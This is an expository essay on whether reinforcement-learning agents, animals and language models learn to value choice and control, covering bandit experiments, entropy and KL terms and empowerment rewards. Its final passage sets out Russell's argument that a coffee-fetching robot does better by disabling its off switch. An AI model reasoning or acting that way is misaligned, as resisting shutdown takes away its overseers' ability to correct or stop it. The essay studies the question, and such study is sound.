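People can overvalue an item they chose without preferring to choose. The participants compared characters with one another, but the test did not let them decide between picking the next character and having it assigned. A preference for choosing develops only if the inflated value passes back from the chosen item to the situation that offers the choice.

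The learning rule from the noughts-and-crosses program can make choice itself valuable. Suppose a learner goes through either a free door, where it picks a slot machine, or a forced door, where someone assigns it one. Every machine pays 1 with probability 0.5. After its own picks, the learner uses a learning rate of 0.3 when the machine pays and 0.1 when it doesn't. After assigned plays, it uses 0.1 for both. It therefore comes to value the machines behind the free door at 0.75 and those behind the forced door at 0.5. The rule moves each door's value towards the value of the machines behind it, so the doors also approach 0.75 and 0.5. The learner then prefers the free door, and would keep preferring it unless the assigned machines paid more than 75% of the time. This is a choice premium of 25 percentage points, although the learner's reward function contains nothing about choice.

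The result depends on how the learner values the doors. If it values each door only by the final reward, it will learn that both lead to a reward half the time. It chose both doors freely, so any inflation applies equally to both, and it develops no preference for the free door.

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people learn through reward to value choice itself. Ly and colleagues report that the striatum responds more to a cue that a choice is coming than to a cue that none is. They suggest that prediction errors after people's own actions reinforce their preference for choosing. However, an inborn liking for choice could produce the same response.

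For a freely chosen 75% image, participants in Munuera and colleagues' study had an indifference point of 0.88. Under the formula, a learner would come to value the image at 0.88 if good surprises after free choices counted about 2.4 times as much as bad ones. That asymmetry is moderate, so the mechanism could in principle account for the whole premium they measured in that condition.

Lopsided learning doesn't easily explain the block in which the better image always gave a reward. People preferred to choose in that block, even though the formula gives the free and the assigned image the same value once learning has finished. The fixed bonus for rewards earned by choosing would still favour free choice when rewards are certain. Lopsided learning may contribute to the human preference, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

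Further trials do not reduce the error in a lopsided learner's estimate, so in the useless-option test it would keep giving up reward for a useless choice as long as the rewards stayed uncertain. It would look exactly like an agent that valued choice intrinsically. An experimenter could tell the two apart by making every reward certain, since only the lopsided learner should then lose interest in choosing.

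### The same asymmetry in trained networks

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, used tasks from human experiments to test whether a language model learns unequally from good and bad surprises. One task came from Chambon and colleagues (2020), who had people learn about pairs of options partly by choosing and partly by observing the outcomes of predetermined choices. People learned more from good surprises than from bad ones after their own choices, but not after predetermined choices. When they also saw the outcome of the option they had rejected, they learned more from its bad surprises. So for both the chosen and the rejected option, they gave more weight to outcomes that made their choice look right.

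Later human experiments provide similar evidence. In two of the experiments in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, a reward influenced people's next choice of task more if they had freely chosen the task that earned it. People were also more likely to repeat a task after choosing it than after being assigned it, and stable preferences for one task explained only part of this.

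Schubert and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, an early language model from Anthropic. They told it that it was visiting four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid half a dollar either 25% or 75% of the time. For each of the 96 visits, the prompt listed Claude's earlier plays and their results, and Claude chose a machine. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stayed fixed, so Claude could learn only from the list in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

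The team looked for the learning rates that best explained Claude's choices. Over 50 runs, these rates averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a much stronger asymmetry than people show. With these rates, the formula gives a final value of about 0.90 for a machine that pays half the time, and about 0.74 and 0.96 for the casinos' 25% and 75% machines. One win raises an estimate from 0.5 to about 0.94, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5.

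The comparison with another player's choices comes from a separate task, where the asymmetry was weaker. In half of the blocks, Claude's own plays were randomly mixed with plays the prompt attributed to someone else. Claude's learning rates after its own choices were 0.35 and 0.08, which would put the value of a machine that pays half the time at about 0.81. A single rate was enough to describe how Claude learned from the other player.

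This result is weaker than it first looks. The prompt told Claude that the other player's winnings did not count towards its own total, so Claude may have learned differently because the rewards belonged to someone else, regardless of who chose. In the experiment by Cockburn and colleagues, by contrast, participants selected the marked character themselves. The evidence for a single rate is also modest. Schubert and colleagues compared it with a model that had separate rates for the other player's wins and losses, and found an average probability of 0.77 for the simpler model.

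Their second set of experiments is more informative for the inference from animals to AI. They used reinforcement learning to train small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on thousands of two-machine problems. Each problem had new odds, so a network could do well only by learning how to learn from wins and losses. The team then fixed the weights and tested the networks on the same tasks as Claude. The networks beat both Claude and people, and showed the same pattern of lopsided learning after free choices and balanced learning after forced ones.

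These small networks were not trained on human text, had no evolutionary history, and were rewarded only with the machines' payouts. Claude might have picked up its habits from human writing, but that can't explain the pattern in these networks. Reward training alone was enough to produce behaviour that looks like the human asymmetry.

### Whether the asymmetry is a mistake

This kind of training tends to produce a nearly optimal strategy for the problems it includes. Schubert and colleagues therefore suggest that lopsided learning may be rational in these tasks, and perhaps in people too. They cite earlier simulations in which lopsided learning performed best under certain patterns of reward.

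The formula helps explain how a wrong estimate can lead to better choices. With learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, two machines that pay 10% and 20% of the time have learned values of 0.25 and 0.43. The gap between them grows from the true 0.10 to 0.18, so a learner that chooses with some randomness will pick the worse machine less often. For machines that pay 80% and 90% of the time, the learned values are 0.92 and 0.96, and the gap shrinks to 0.04. This lopsided learning therefore improves choices when rewards are rare but worsens them when rewards are common.

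*On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* reaches a related conclusion with OpAL*, a later version of the brain model that Cockburn and colleagues built on. OpAL* has one pathway that emphasises good outcomes and another that emphasises bad ones, and dopamine amplifies whichever suits the environment. It outperforms rival models, especially when rewards are rare and there are many possible actions. In a comment published with that study, a reviewer wrote that the higher learning rate for positive errors is a robust finding in people and animals, and that most exceptions come from analyses that start the learner's estimates too low. Schubert and colleagues started theirs at the average reward, which should avoid that problem.

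If the asymmetry helps a system earn reward, training would not tend to remove it, which gives some support to the premise that the resulting drive would survive. But a habit useful for picking machines could reduce reward when picking doors. A network that overvalued the free-choice door would lose reward, and training that included such doors would discourage this. The networks in this study never faced that decision, so their training neither rewarded nor punished a preference for choosing.

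It is also unclear whether the networks overvalued anything. Schubert and colleagues inferred the learning rates by fitting a simple model to the networks' choices. The networks had a separate output that estimated future reward, and training pushed this output towards the rewards that followed. A network could estimate reward accurately there and still choose as if it overvalued its favourite machine, in which case there would be no inflated value to pass back to the door. Schubert and colleagues caution that some other process might produce the pattern, and leave open whether the asymmetry would persist in tasks where it does harm.

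### Results on other language models

The half of the finding about a model's own choices has held up in other models of the same period. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 language models a battery of psychological tests that included the same kind of four-casino task. Of the seven well-known models it discusses in detail, all but Google's text-bison learned far more from good surprises than from bad ones. Two researchers worked on both studies, and *CogBench* did not include the comparison with another player in this task.

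Work on newer models suggests a simpler explanation. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets that might hold gold. When each planet had a 25% chance of yielding gold, the models almost always chose the one labelled X first, then tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, the models chose a single planet at least 80% of the time in between 90% and 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

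A model that repeats its choices after both wins and losses will appear to learn from wins and ignore losses. Fitting two learning rates to its choices could therefore produce a high rate for good surprises and a low one for bad surprises. Repetition might also explain the difference between Claude's own plays and the other player's, since a tendency to repeat one's own choices would not extend to someone else's. Wang and colleagues fitted only one learning rate, so they did not test the asymmetry, but they recommend that future analyses include a tendency to repeat choices. The experiment with Japanese characters is less open to this objection because participants had selected the free and forced twins equally often.

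*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that training can add to this focus on options that have already given rewards. Some of its language models learned to choose among several slot machines by reinforcement learning, and others by imitating examples. Both groups improved a great deal, and the models trained by reinforcement learning did better on new kinds of machine. The models improved mainly by exploiting known rewards in more sophisticated ways. This is compatible with lopsided learning but doesn't show it, because a model can exploit a good option heavily without overvaluing it.

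Neither of these newer studies compared a model's own choices with assigned ones, so they don't replicate or contradict the result on Claude v1.3. None of the studies of language models or small networks described here measured a choice premium. An experimenter could measure one by giving a model the two-stage test that people took and counting the winnings towards its total whether it picked the machine or had one assigned.

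## Which training algorithms put a value on options

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes. The first leads to a single action with a reward of 1.10, and the second leads to a choice of four actions, each with a reward of 1.00. An agent that maximises reward alone takes the first route, because the second yields 0.10 less whichever action it picks. It would do the same if the second route offered four hundred such actions. Unequal learning rates would not change this, because every reward is certain.

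However, many training algorithms maximise something besides reward, or estimate reward with a systematic error. Only some of them would send the agent down the second route, so knowing that a system learned from reward is not enough to tell whether it will value options.

### Maximum-entropy training

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing its task. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, from zero when it always takes the same action to $\ln n$ when it picks each of $n$ actions equally often. The agent maximises its reward plus $t$ times its entropy at every step, where $t$ sets how much randomness counts. Designers use this method to keep agents exploring and to make their behaviour robust to disturbances.

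Suppose a state offers $n$ actions that are each worth $q$. Every mixture of them earns $q$, so the agent does best by picking them all equally often, and the state is worth

$$V = q + t \ln n.$$

With $t = 0.1$, the first route is worth $1.10 + 0.1 \ln 1 = 1.10$ and the second $1.00 + 0.1 \ln 4 = 1.139$, so the second is worth more. The agent also randomises at the fork, so it takes the second route only about 60% of the time. Each time it does, it gives up 0.10 of reward for options that add no reward.

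The choice premium here is $t \ln n$, which grows with the number of actions. With two actions the premium would be only 0.069, too little to make up the difference in reward, but with three it would be enough. Pigeons' preference for free choice, by contrast, does not reliably grow with the number of keys.

If the actions differ in value, the formula becomes

$$V = t \ln \sum_a e^{q_a/t},$$

which, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, approaches the value of the best action as $t$ shrinks to zero. Every additional action adds something to the sum, even a poor one. If one action on the second route paid 1.00 and the other three paid 0.90, the route would still score 1.074.

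This premium fits the definition of intrinsic value, and practice does not remove it while $t$ stays fixed, because entropy is part of what the training maximises. But the agent values being able to act at random, which is not quite the same as having control, so four buttons that all do the same thing count as four options.

The lost reward can be much larger than 0.10. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes an agent whose first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, a narrow band covering a tenth of the possible actions earns 1, and any other action loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. With an entropy weight of 1, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad state about −0.3, because the agent must act precisely in the good state but can do anything in the bad one. Soft actor-critic, a standard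 maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, a common algorithm that does not count entropy as reward, learned to go to the good one. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states of this kind to a problem can make any behaviour at a chosen point optimal for a maximum-entropy agent, without changing which behaviour earns the most reward.

An agent can also collect more entropy reward by making an episode last longer. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) placed an agent on a chain of five positions, where each step gave a reward of −0.05 until the agent reached the far end and the episode stopped. With an entropy weight of 0.2, acting at random added a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gained a net 0.09 per step by not finishing, and it hardly ever learned to finish. In another task, a two-legged robot did the splits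 instead of walking, which kept the episode going without the risk of a fall.

Soft actor-critic usually adjusts the weight on the entropy reward automatically, and the reward tends to fade during training. The premium on options fades with it, although Yu and colleagues found that the robot took a long time to stop doing the splits even after the entropy reward had become very small.

### Entropy in the policy update alone

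An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus when they update the policy but leave entropy out of the rewards they credit to earlier actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes this bonus as a helper term, whereas in maximum-entropy methods entropy is part of the main objective.

This difference affects which route the agent takes at the fork. On the second route, the bonus makes the agent spread its choices evenly over the four actions, but the update at the fork counts only the rewards that follow, 1.10 for the first route and 1.00 for the second. The bonus also adds some randomness at the fork, so with $t = 0.1$ the agent takes the second route about 27% of the time. That figure would be the same if the second route had one action or four hundred. As with the slot machines behind the free and forced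 doors, a value attached to choosing can lead the agent to seek a choice only if that value reaches the point where the agent decides whether to have one.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) calls the narrower version "naive" because it ignores how an action affects entropy at later steps. On a set of Atari games, the full version did as well as the narrower one, or possibly better. Yu and colleagues compared the two on a wider range of simulated robot tasks and found that the narrower version generally did as well or better. The narrower version also learned to reach the end of the chain. Designers can therefore get much of the benefit of entropy without making their agents put extra value on options.

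### A penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often want it to stay close to an earlier version of itself. They subtract a penalty, $t$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version, called the reference model. If the reference gives action $a$ the probability $\rho(a)$, the value of a state becomes

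$$V = t \ln \sum_a \rho(a)\, e^{q_a/t}.$$

A uniform reference gives each of $n$ actions probability $1/n$. If every action is worth $q$, the sum is $n \times \frac{1}{n} \times e^{q/t}$, so $V = q$ for any $n$. The second route is then worth 1.00, less than the first. Extra actions add nothing to $V$ because the reference already spreads probability over them, and the agent gains nothing by doing the same.

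Worse options even lower a route's value, because the reference puts some of its probability on them and the agent incurs a penalty for avoiding them. The table compares the methods with $t = 0.1$; the first route is worth 1.10 in every row.

| What training maximises | Second route, four actions at 1.00 | How often the agent takes it | Second route, one action at 1.00 and three at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
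| Reward alone | 1.00 | never | 1.00 |
| Reward plus entropy at every step | 1.139 | 60% | 1.074 |
| Reward, with entropy in the policy update alone | 1.00 | 27% | 0.948 |
| Reward minus a penalty against a uniform reference | 1.00 | 27% | 0.936 |

When every state has the same number of actions, the entropy bonus and the penalty against a uniform reference differ only by a constant per step. Schulman and colleagues found that this constant still made a large difference on Atari games, because a small reward at every step encourages longer games. The same effect kept the agent on the chain from finishing.

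A real reference model is not uniform, so suppose it takes the second route 80% of the time. The trained agent's odds of taking that route are then $4 \times e^{-1}$, or about 1.47 to 1, which is a probability of about 60%. Maximum-entropy training gives the same result because it is equivalent to using a reference that picks evenly among the five complete paths, four of which follow the second route. With a weaker penalty of $t = 0.02$, the probability drops to under 3%. The penalty can therefore preserve a preference for options that the reference model already has, but it does not create one.

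### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning can mistakenly favour states that offer more options. It estimates the value of each action in a state and treats the state as worth the highest of these estimates. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one usually belongs to an action that has been lucky so far.

Suppose $n$ actions have the same true value, and the learner has sampled each one $m$ times with noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m}$. The highest estimate is too high by about $c_n/\sqrt{m}$ on average, where $c_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten actions, $c_n$ is about 1.54, so after 25 samples of each, the learner overvalues the state by an average of $1.54 \times 0.2$, or about 0.31.

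If the rewards at the fork are noisy in this way, the estimate for the single action on the first route is unbiased and averages 1.10. The four actions on the second route have $c_n = 1.03$, so after 25 samples of each, that route looks worth 1.21. The error halves each time the number of samples quadruples, and after a little over 100 samples per action, the first route looks better on average.

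Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give an example in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1. Going left is therefore worse on average, but early in training some of the many actions look profitable by luck, so a Q-learning agent goes left far more often than right. The preference later shrinks but does not vanish entirely in their example, because the agent's fixed step size keeps its estimates fluctuating.

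To fix this, the learner can keep two sets of estimates built from separate samples, using one to pick the best-looking action and the other to value it. Luck in the first set does not carry over to the second, so at the fork the learner correctly values the second route at 1.00. When the actions differ in value, this method tends to undervalue the state because it sometimes picks a worse action.

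In a long test where the extra options are useless, an ordinary Q-learning agent's apparent preference for options would therefore fade, but an agent given maximum-entropy training with a fixed entropy weight would still place extra value on them.

### Empowerment as a reward

Designers can also make control the goal. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) trained agents whose reward was, on average, the logarithm of the number of distinct options they had. Options count as distinct only if an observer could tell from the final state which one the agent had followed. If two of three options lead to the same place and the third leads elsewhere, the agent has two distinct options.

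At the fork, this reward depends on where the four actions lead. If they lead to four different states, the second route earns a bonus of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ times the weight the designer gives to empowerment, which outweighs the 0.10 of lost reward when the weight is above about 0.07. If all four lead to the same state, the bonus is zero, so an empowerment agent would not give up 0.10 of reward to have the four duplicate actions, although a maximum-entropy agent would.

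An agent in a small grid world, given no task, learned 30 different ways of moving, each leading to a different part of the grid, even though the environment sometimes pushed it in a random direction. In a second grid, a narrow corridor opened onto a square where a wrong move sent the agent to a trap that was hard to leave. Calculations that assumed a fixed sequence of moves gave the square very low empowerment, and an agent that followed them would stay in the safe corridor. Once the agent could check its position before each move, it learned to cross the square to many different places. The places an empowerment-seeking agent prefers therefore depend on its skill, and as it becomes more capable it could start seeking out situations it had previously avoided.

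The designer wrote this kind of drive into the reward, so we don't need an analogy with animals to explain it. Song and colleagues, by contrast, measure empowerment but do not train agents to seek it.

### What current language models use

The public technical reports *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026) describe in detail how developers trained two open-weight Chinese large language models. Both developers used versions of a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and each answer receives a score. The training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

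If half the answers in a group took each route at the fork, the average reward would be 1.05. Answers that took the first route would score 0.05 above the average, and those that took the second would score 0.05 below it. Training would move the model towards the first route, regardless of the number of actions on the second. Neither objective contains an entropy term or a reward for control. This method also does not take a maximum over estimated action values, so it avoids the error in Q-learning.

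Without an entropy term, this kind of training tends to narrow a model's choices. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how models can come to put nearly all their probability on a few possible next tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, and traces this mainly to the tokens that training reinforces. Researchers have tried many ways to prevent this, and most resemble the narrower use of entropy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) tests a baseline that adds entropy to the GRPO objective with a weight of only 0.001. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) describes a variant that gives extra credit to tokens the model writes when it is uncertain, but none to the earlier tokens that led to that uncertainty. Neither method would draw a model towards situations with more options. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*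 (2025) reports that ordinary entropy bonuses bring little benefit in language models, which gives developers little reason to use a stronger version.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other bonuses, which reward a model for unfamiliar or varied answers. A bonus for a whole answer could have more effect on which route the model takes, because it is credited to every step that led to the answer. But it rewards novelty, so an unfamiliar route with one available action would get a larger bonus than a familiar one with four.

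Developers differ over the penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek-V3.2 includes it but weakens or drops it in some areas, such as mathematics, and GLM-5 omits it when training on reasoning tasks. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty's position in the algorithm also matters. Older methods subtract the penalty from the reward, so drift at a late step counts against the earlier steps that led there. GRPO puts it in the loss, the quantity that each update reduces, where it adjusts each token separately and does not optimise the intended objective. The paper reports better results from a version that subtracts the penalty from the reward. If developers adopt this version, a reference model's habits, including any liking for options, will have more influence on which situations the trained model steers towards.

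Some newer methods for training agents use a value function again, because generating a group of attempts at a long task takes a lot of compute. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate value model so that the agent can learn from one attempt at a time, while *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses one attempt without a value model. A value model in this kind of training predicts how well the current policy will do on average. It does not take the highest of several estimates, so it should not overvalue a state just because many actions are available there.

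Training can push a model towards options even when it rewards only success. Suppose a model chooses between two routes, each ending in a choice of ten actions. On the first route, one action gives a reward of 1.10. On the second, four actions each give 1.00. All the other actions give nothing. A model that still picks actions at random averages 0.11 on the first route and 0.40 on the second, so training pushes it towards the second. Favouring the second route is correct for an agent that makes mistakes, and the value of the extra options is instrumental. But if the model's choices narrow before it has found the one good action on the first route, it may keep taking the second long after it has become skilled enough to do better.

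Such a habit may also survive because training doesn't penalise it. GLM-5's reasoning tasks score answers only as successes or failures. If every answer in a group succeeds, each score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from them, even if it took useless options in some of them. DeepSeek-V3.2's training also penalises length in reasoning and agent tasks, so taking a useless option would slightly reduce the reward if it made the answer longer.

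## Evolved drives, learned values and imitation of people

An AI system's reward function comes from its designers, while natural selection shaped what an animal's brain finds rewarding. During its lifetime, the animal learns which places, actions and situations lead to those rewards. Either evolution or learning could make it value control, so we can't tell where its liking for choice came from just by knowing that its brain learns from reward.

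If natural selection made control rewarding in itself, an AI system will have an equivalent reward only if its designers add one. If animals instead learned to value control because it led to food and safety, AI training is a closer parallel, since it also begins with a reward for something other than control.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training because the two processes retain learning very differently. The animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning between them, but all of it is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of traits passes to the next generation. In AI training, the updates accumulate in one network, much as learning accumulates in one brain.

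### A search over reward functions

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated both processes together. A learner spent its life trying to earn reward, while an outer search tried many reward functions and kept the one whose learners ended up fittest. Fitness was a score that stood in for reproductive success. In symbols, the search looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)],$$

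where $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is the life history of a learner that uses the reward function $r$ in that environment, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The learner's own updates use only $r$.

In the first experiment, a small grid had food in one corner and water in another, and these corners changed from one life to the next. Each step on which the learner was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty learner could not eat. Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry learner −0.05 per step while it was thirsty and −0.01 while it was not. Every reward function that beat the best food-only reward included a penalty for thirst. Learners rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty drank so much that they ate too little.

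The second experiment produced something like play. Food was inside two boxes, and the learner had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry learner −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. Learners with this function therefore kept opening the empty boxes, and were already opening them when food appeared. Learners rewarded only for eating had to discover then that boxes were worth opening.

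The follow-up paper *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, added a world with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and after the learner ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The learner could see a worm only when standing on it. The reward combined a term for eating with one for taking actions it had not recently tried in that place.

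| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the learner moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The learner rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. It got stuck because it kept predicting food where it had found some before. The best reward function put most of its weight on something that does not itself increase fitness.

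These simulations show that selection can produce a reward function that rewards a means to an end. They don't show that selection built in a liking for choice, because the search could only combine features the researchers had chosen, such as thirst, open boxes and unfamiliar actions. None of the candidate rewards depended on how many options the learner had or how much control it exerted.

Animal studies of curiosity support the evolved route more directly. As Singh and colleagues recount, hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. The opportunity to explore keeps its appeal even when no food follows, whereas things that an animal values only because they predict food lose their appeal once food stops following them. Children also begin exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploration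 brings rewards. A liking for control could have the same origin, but the choice experiments with people and animals do not settle whether it does.

### Why selection would reward a means

A reward for a means can make up for a learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, returned to the corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that planned fewer than eight steps ahead often could not foresee any food, so a reward for unfamiliar actions helped guide its choices. At some depths, this reward helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. Reaching the worm never required planning more than eight steps ahead, so an agent that could plan that far acted optimally with only a reward for eating.

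The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a similar argument about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants by aiming directly at having them. People lack that understanding, so it helped their ancestors to value steps along the way, such as eating and sex.

If a taste for control evolved for this reason, it is a trait of creatures with limited foresight, and a system that plans well would need it less. But AI systems work on tasks much longer than eight steps, and they too have limited foresight. Sorg and his colleagues conclude that designers should often give a limited agent goals that differ from the designers' own.

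A feeling of freedom might also help a learner. When a reward arrives late, the learner must imagine having acted differently to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward. *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rehn, 2021) proposes that this is why people believe they could have acted differently. Rehn measures freedom by converting the estimated values of the available actions into probabilities and taking their entropy. Two equally good actions give 1 bit of freedom, which falls to about 0.1 bits if one action is so much better that its probability is 99%. Rehn argues that states with high freedom are desirable because the learner can explore there at little risk and may find a better way to act.

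Natural selection could have made such states pleasant for that reason. But any learner with delayed rewards would benefit in the same way, so the argument doesn't favour an evolved liking over a learned one. It also doesn't explain why freedom would be useful once there is nothing left to learn. By Rehn's measure, a choice between plague and cholera is highly free because both are about equally bad, yet pigeons and macaques sometimes avoided choices that included a bad option.

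### Counterparts that designers supply

AI designers sometimes build in drives, as natural selection may have done for animals. Besides empowerment, *Minding Motivation* (2025) lists curiosity, novelty and skill-learning among the psychological concepts that researchers have turned into extra rewards. These rewards can misfire, as in Lidayan, Dennis and Russell's example of an agent that fixates on a noisy television screen because the screen always shows something new.

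Whether an extra reward creates a lasting taste for options depends on its form. Suppose the designer gives each state a score of 0.05 for every action available there, and rewards the agent for the change in score whenever it moves. In the fork from the previous section, the starting point offers two routes and so scores 0.10. The first route leads to one action, with a score of 0.05, and the second to four actions, with a score of 0.20. The end scores zero. If future rewards count in full, the changes in score add up to

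$$(0.05 - 0.10) + (0 - 0.05) = -0.10$$

on the first route and

$$(0.20 - 0.10) + (0 - 0.20) = -0.10$$

on the second. The agent gains from reaching the four actions but loses that gain when it leaves them. The first route still pays 0.10 more, so the agent's best choice is the same as before.

Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.05 for every action available in each state the agent reaches after the fork. The first route then yields a total reward of 1.15 and the second 1.20, so the agent takes the second, giving up 0.10 of task reward to have more options.

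Researchers call the first kind of bonus a shaping reward. It has the same effect as starting the learner with different value estimates, which further learning corrects. A designer can therefore use one to guide an agent towards options early in training without giving it a permanent liking for them. Singh and colleagues note that the intrinsic rewards psychologists describe are different, because they last as long as the reward for food.

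AI designers also do something like the outer search when they try various rewards and keep those that give good results. A bonus for control could become standard this way, even if nobody intended to build agents that like control.

### What genes can specify

The argument for the learned route starts from a limit on what genes can do. In the 2022 essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner compares genes to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will develop a concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't know beforehand where in the network it will be, so can't write code that gives a reward whenever the concept becomes active. Turner thinks genes have the same problem, because most learned concepts are probably held in the cortex, the outer part of the brain, and its connections probably start out random. Genes can wire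 a detector for cute faces to nerve cells in the eye, since those cells have predictable positions. But Turner infers that genes can't directly specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or seeking power.

Genes might be able to reach learned concepts more easily if those concepts ended up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that detected the concept of a person where sighted people have it would miss it in blind people, yet blind people care about others too. Turner raised his estimate of the chance that genes directly reach several of these interesting mental events from 4% to 8%, then lowered it to about 3%.

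If Turner is right, people learn their desire for power from simpler inborn rewards and from experience, which would make them more like trained AI systems. The idea worries Turner less than it might, because it also implies that simple rewards can lead people to care about one another.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how inborn rewards could still become linked to learned concepts. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which has inborn circuits that react to certain sights, smells and states of the body. The learning subsystem comes to predict those reactions, so the thought of a spider can set off some of the same fear as the sight of one. A reader summarising this theory in the discussion of Turner's essay adds that the steering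 subsystem can reward a plan the person has only imagined. On this view, genes don't need to specify where in the brain a concept will be, because learning connects the concept to the inborn reaction.

Other readers offer similar ideas. One cites imprinting in chicks, which hatch with a crude detector for large moving things nearby. The detector normally leads a chick to learn who its parents are, but can also make it follow a human or a glider. Another reader argues that the brain had circuits for hunger and danger before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex learned to predict their signals. Turner accepts that genes can guide learning indirectly, but objects that the known cases of imprinting rely on direct sensory signals, so they don't explain how genes could single out an idea as abstract as power.

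But a liking for choice may not need an abstract idea. In the model of Cockburn and colleagues, free and assigned actions trigger different signals in the basal ganglia. Genes could strengthen the effect of the signal for free actions without specifying any concept of freedom, and Turner allows that genes can set up the brain's learning machinery. The reward for unfamiliar actions in the corridors also needed no abstract idea, since the learner only had to count how long ago it had last taken each action. Turner's argument is therefore stronger against an inborn desire for wealth or high office than against an inborn preference for two keys over one.

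Research on heredity doesn't easily settle the matter either. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people, to criticise the learned account. But genes can influence values by changing how strongly someone learns from reward, so a value can run in families without any gene coding for it. One reader of Turner's essay suggests the stricter test of looking for a gene whose only visible effect is on how its carriers think about seeking power.

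If a liking is learned, we must also explain how it could persist after the rewards behind it stop. *Value Internalization* (2024) simulates one way this could happen. While a caregiver is present, the agent trains an internal model to predict the caregiver's approval. When the caregiver leaves, the model supplies the missing reward, so the agent doesn't unlearn what it was taught and can apply it to new tasks. If approval had often followed independent choices, such a model might go on rewarding them. However, this requires a component that turns past approval into present reward, which an agent that learns only from task rewards lacks. Some AI training does use learned reward models, and these may reward as an end something that people value only as a means.

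### Machines that never evolved

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, neuroscientist Anthony Zador and AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two occur together in humans. Our ancestors competed for survival and status, and natural selection favoured those who wanted to win. Zador and LeCun concluded that because AI systems never went through this process, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

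In the online debate that followed, the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that an agent needs no such drive to resist people. He imagined a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. Let $q$ be the chance that someone switches it off on the way, and suppose that disabling the switch reduces its reward by $c$. Its expected reward is $1-q$ if it leaves the switch alone and $1-c$ if it disables it, so the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever $q$ is greater than $c$. If disabling the switch doesn't reduce its reward, even a tiny risk of being switched off makes disabling it the better choice.

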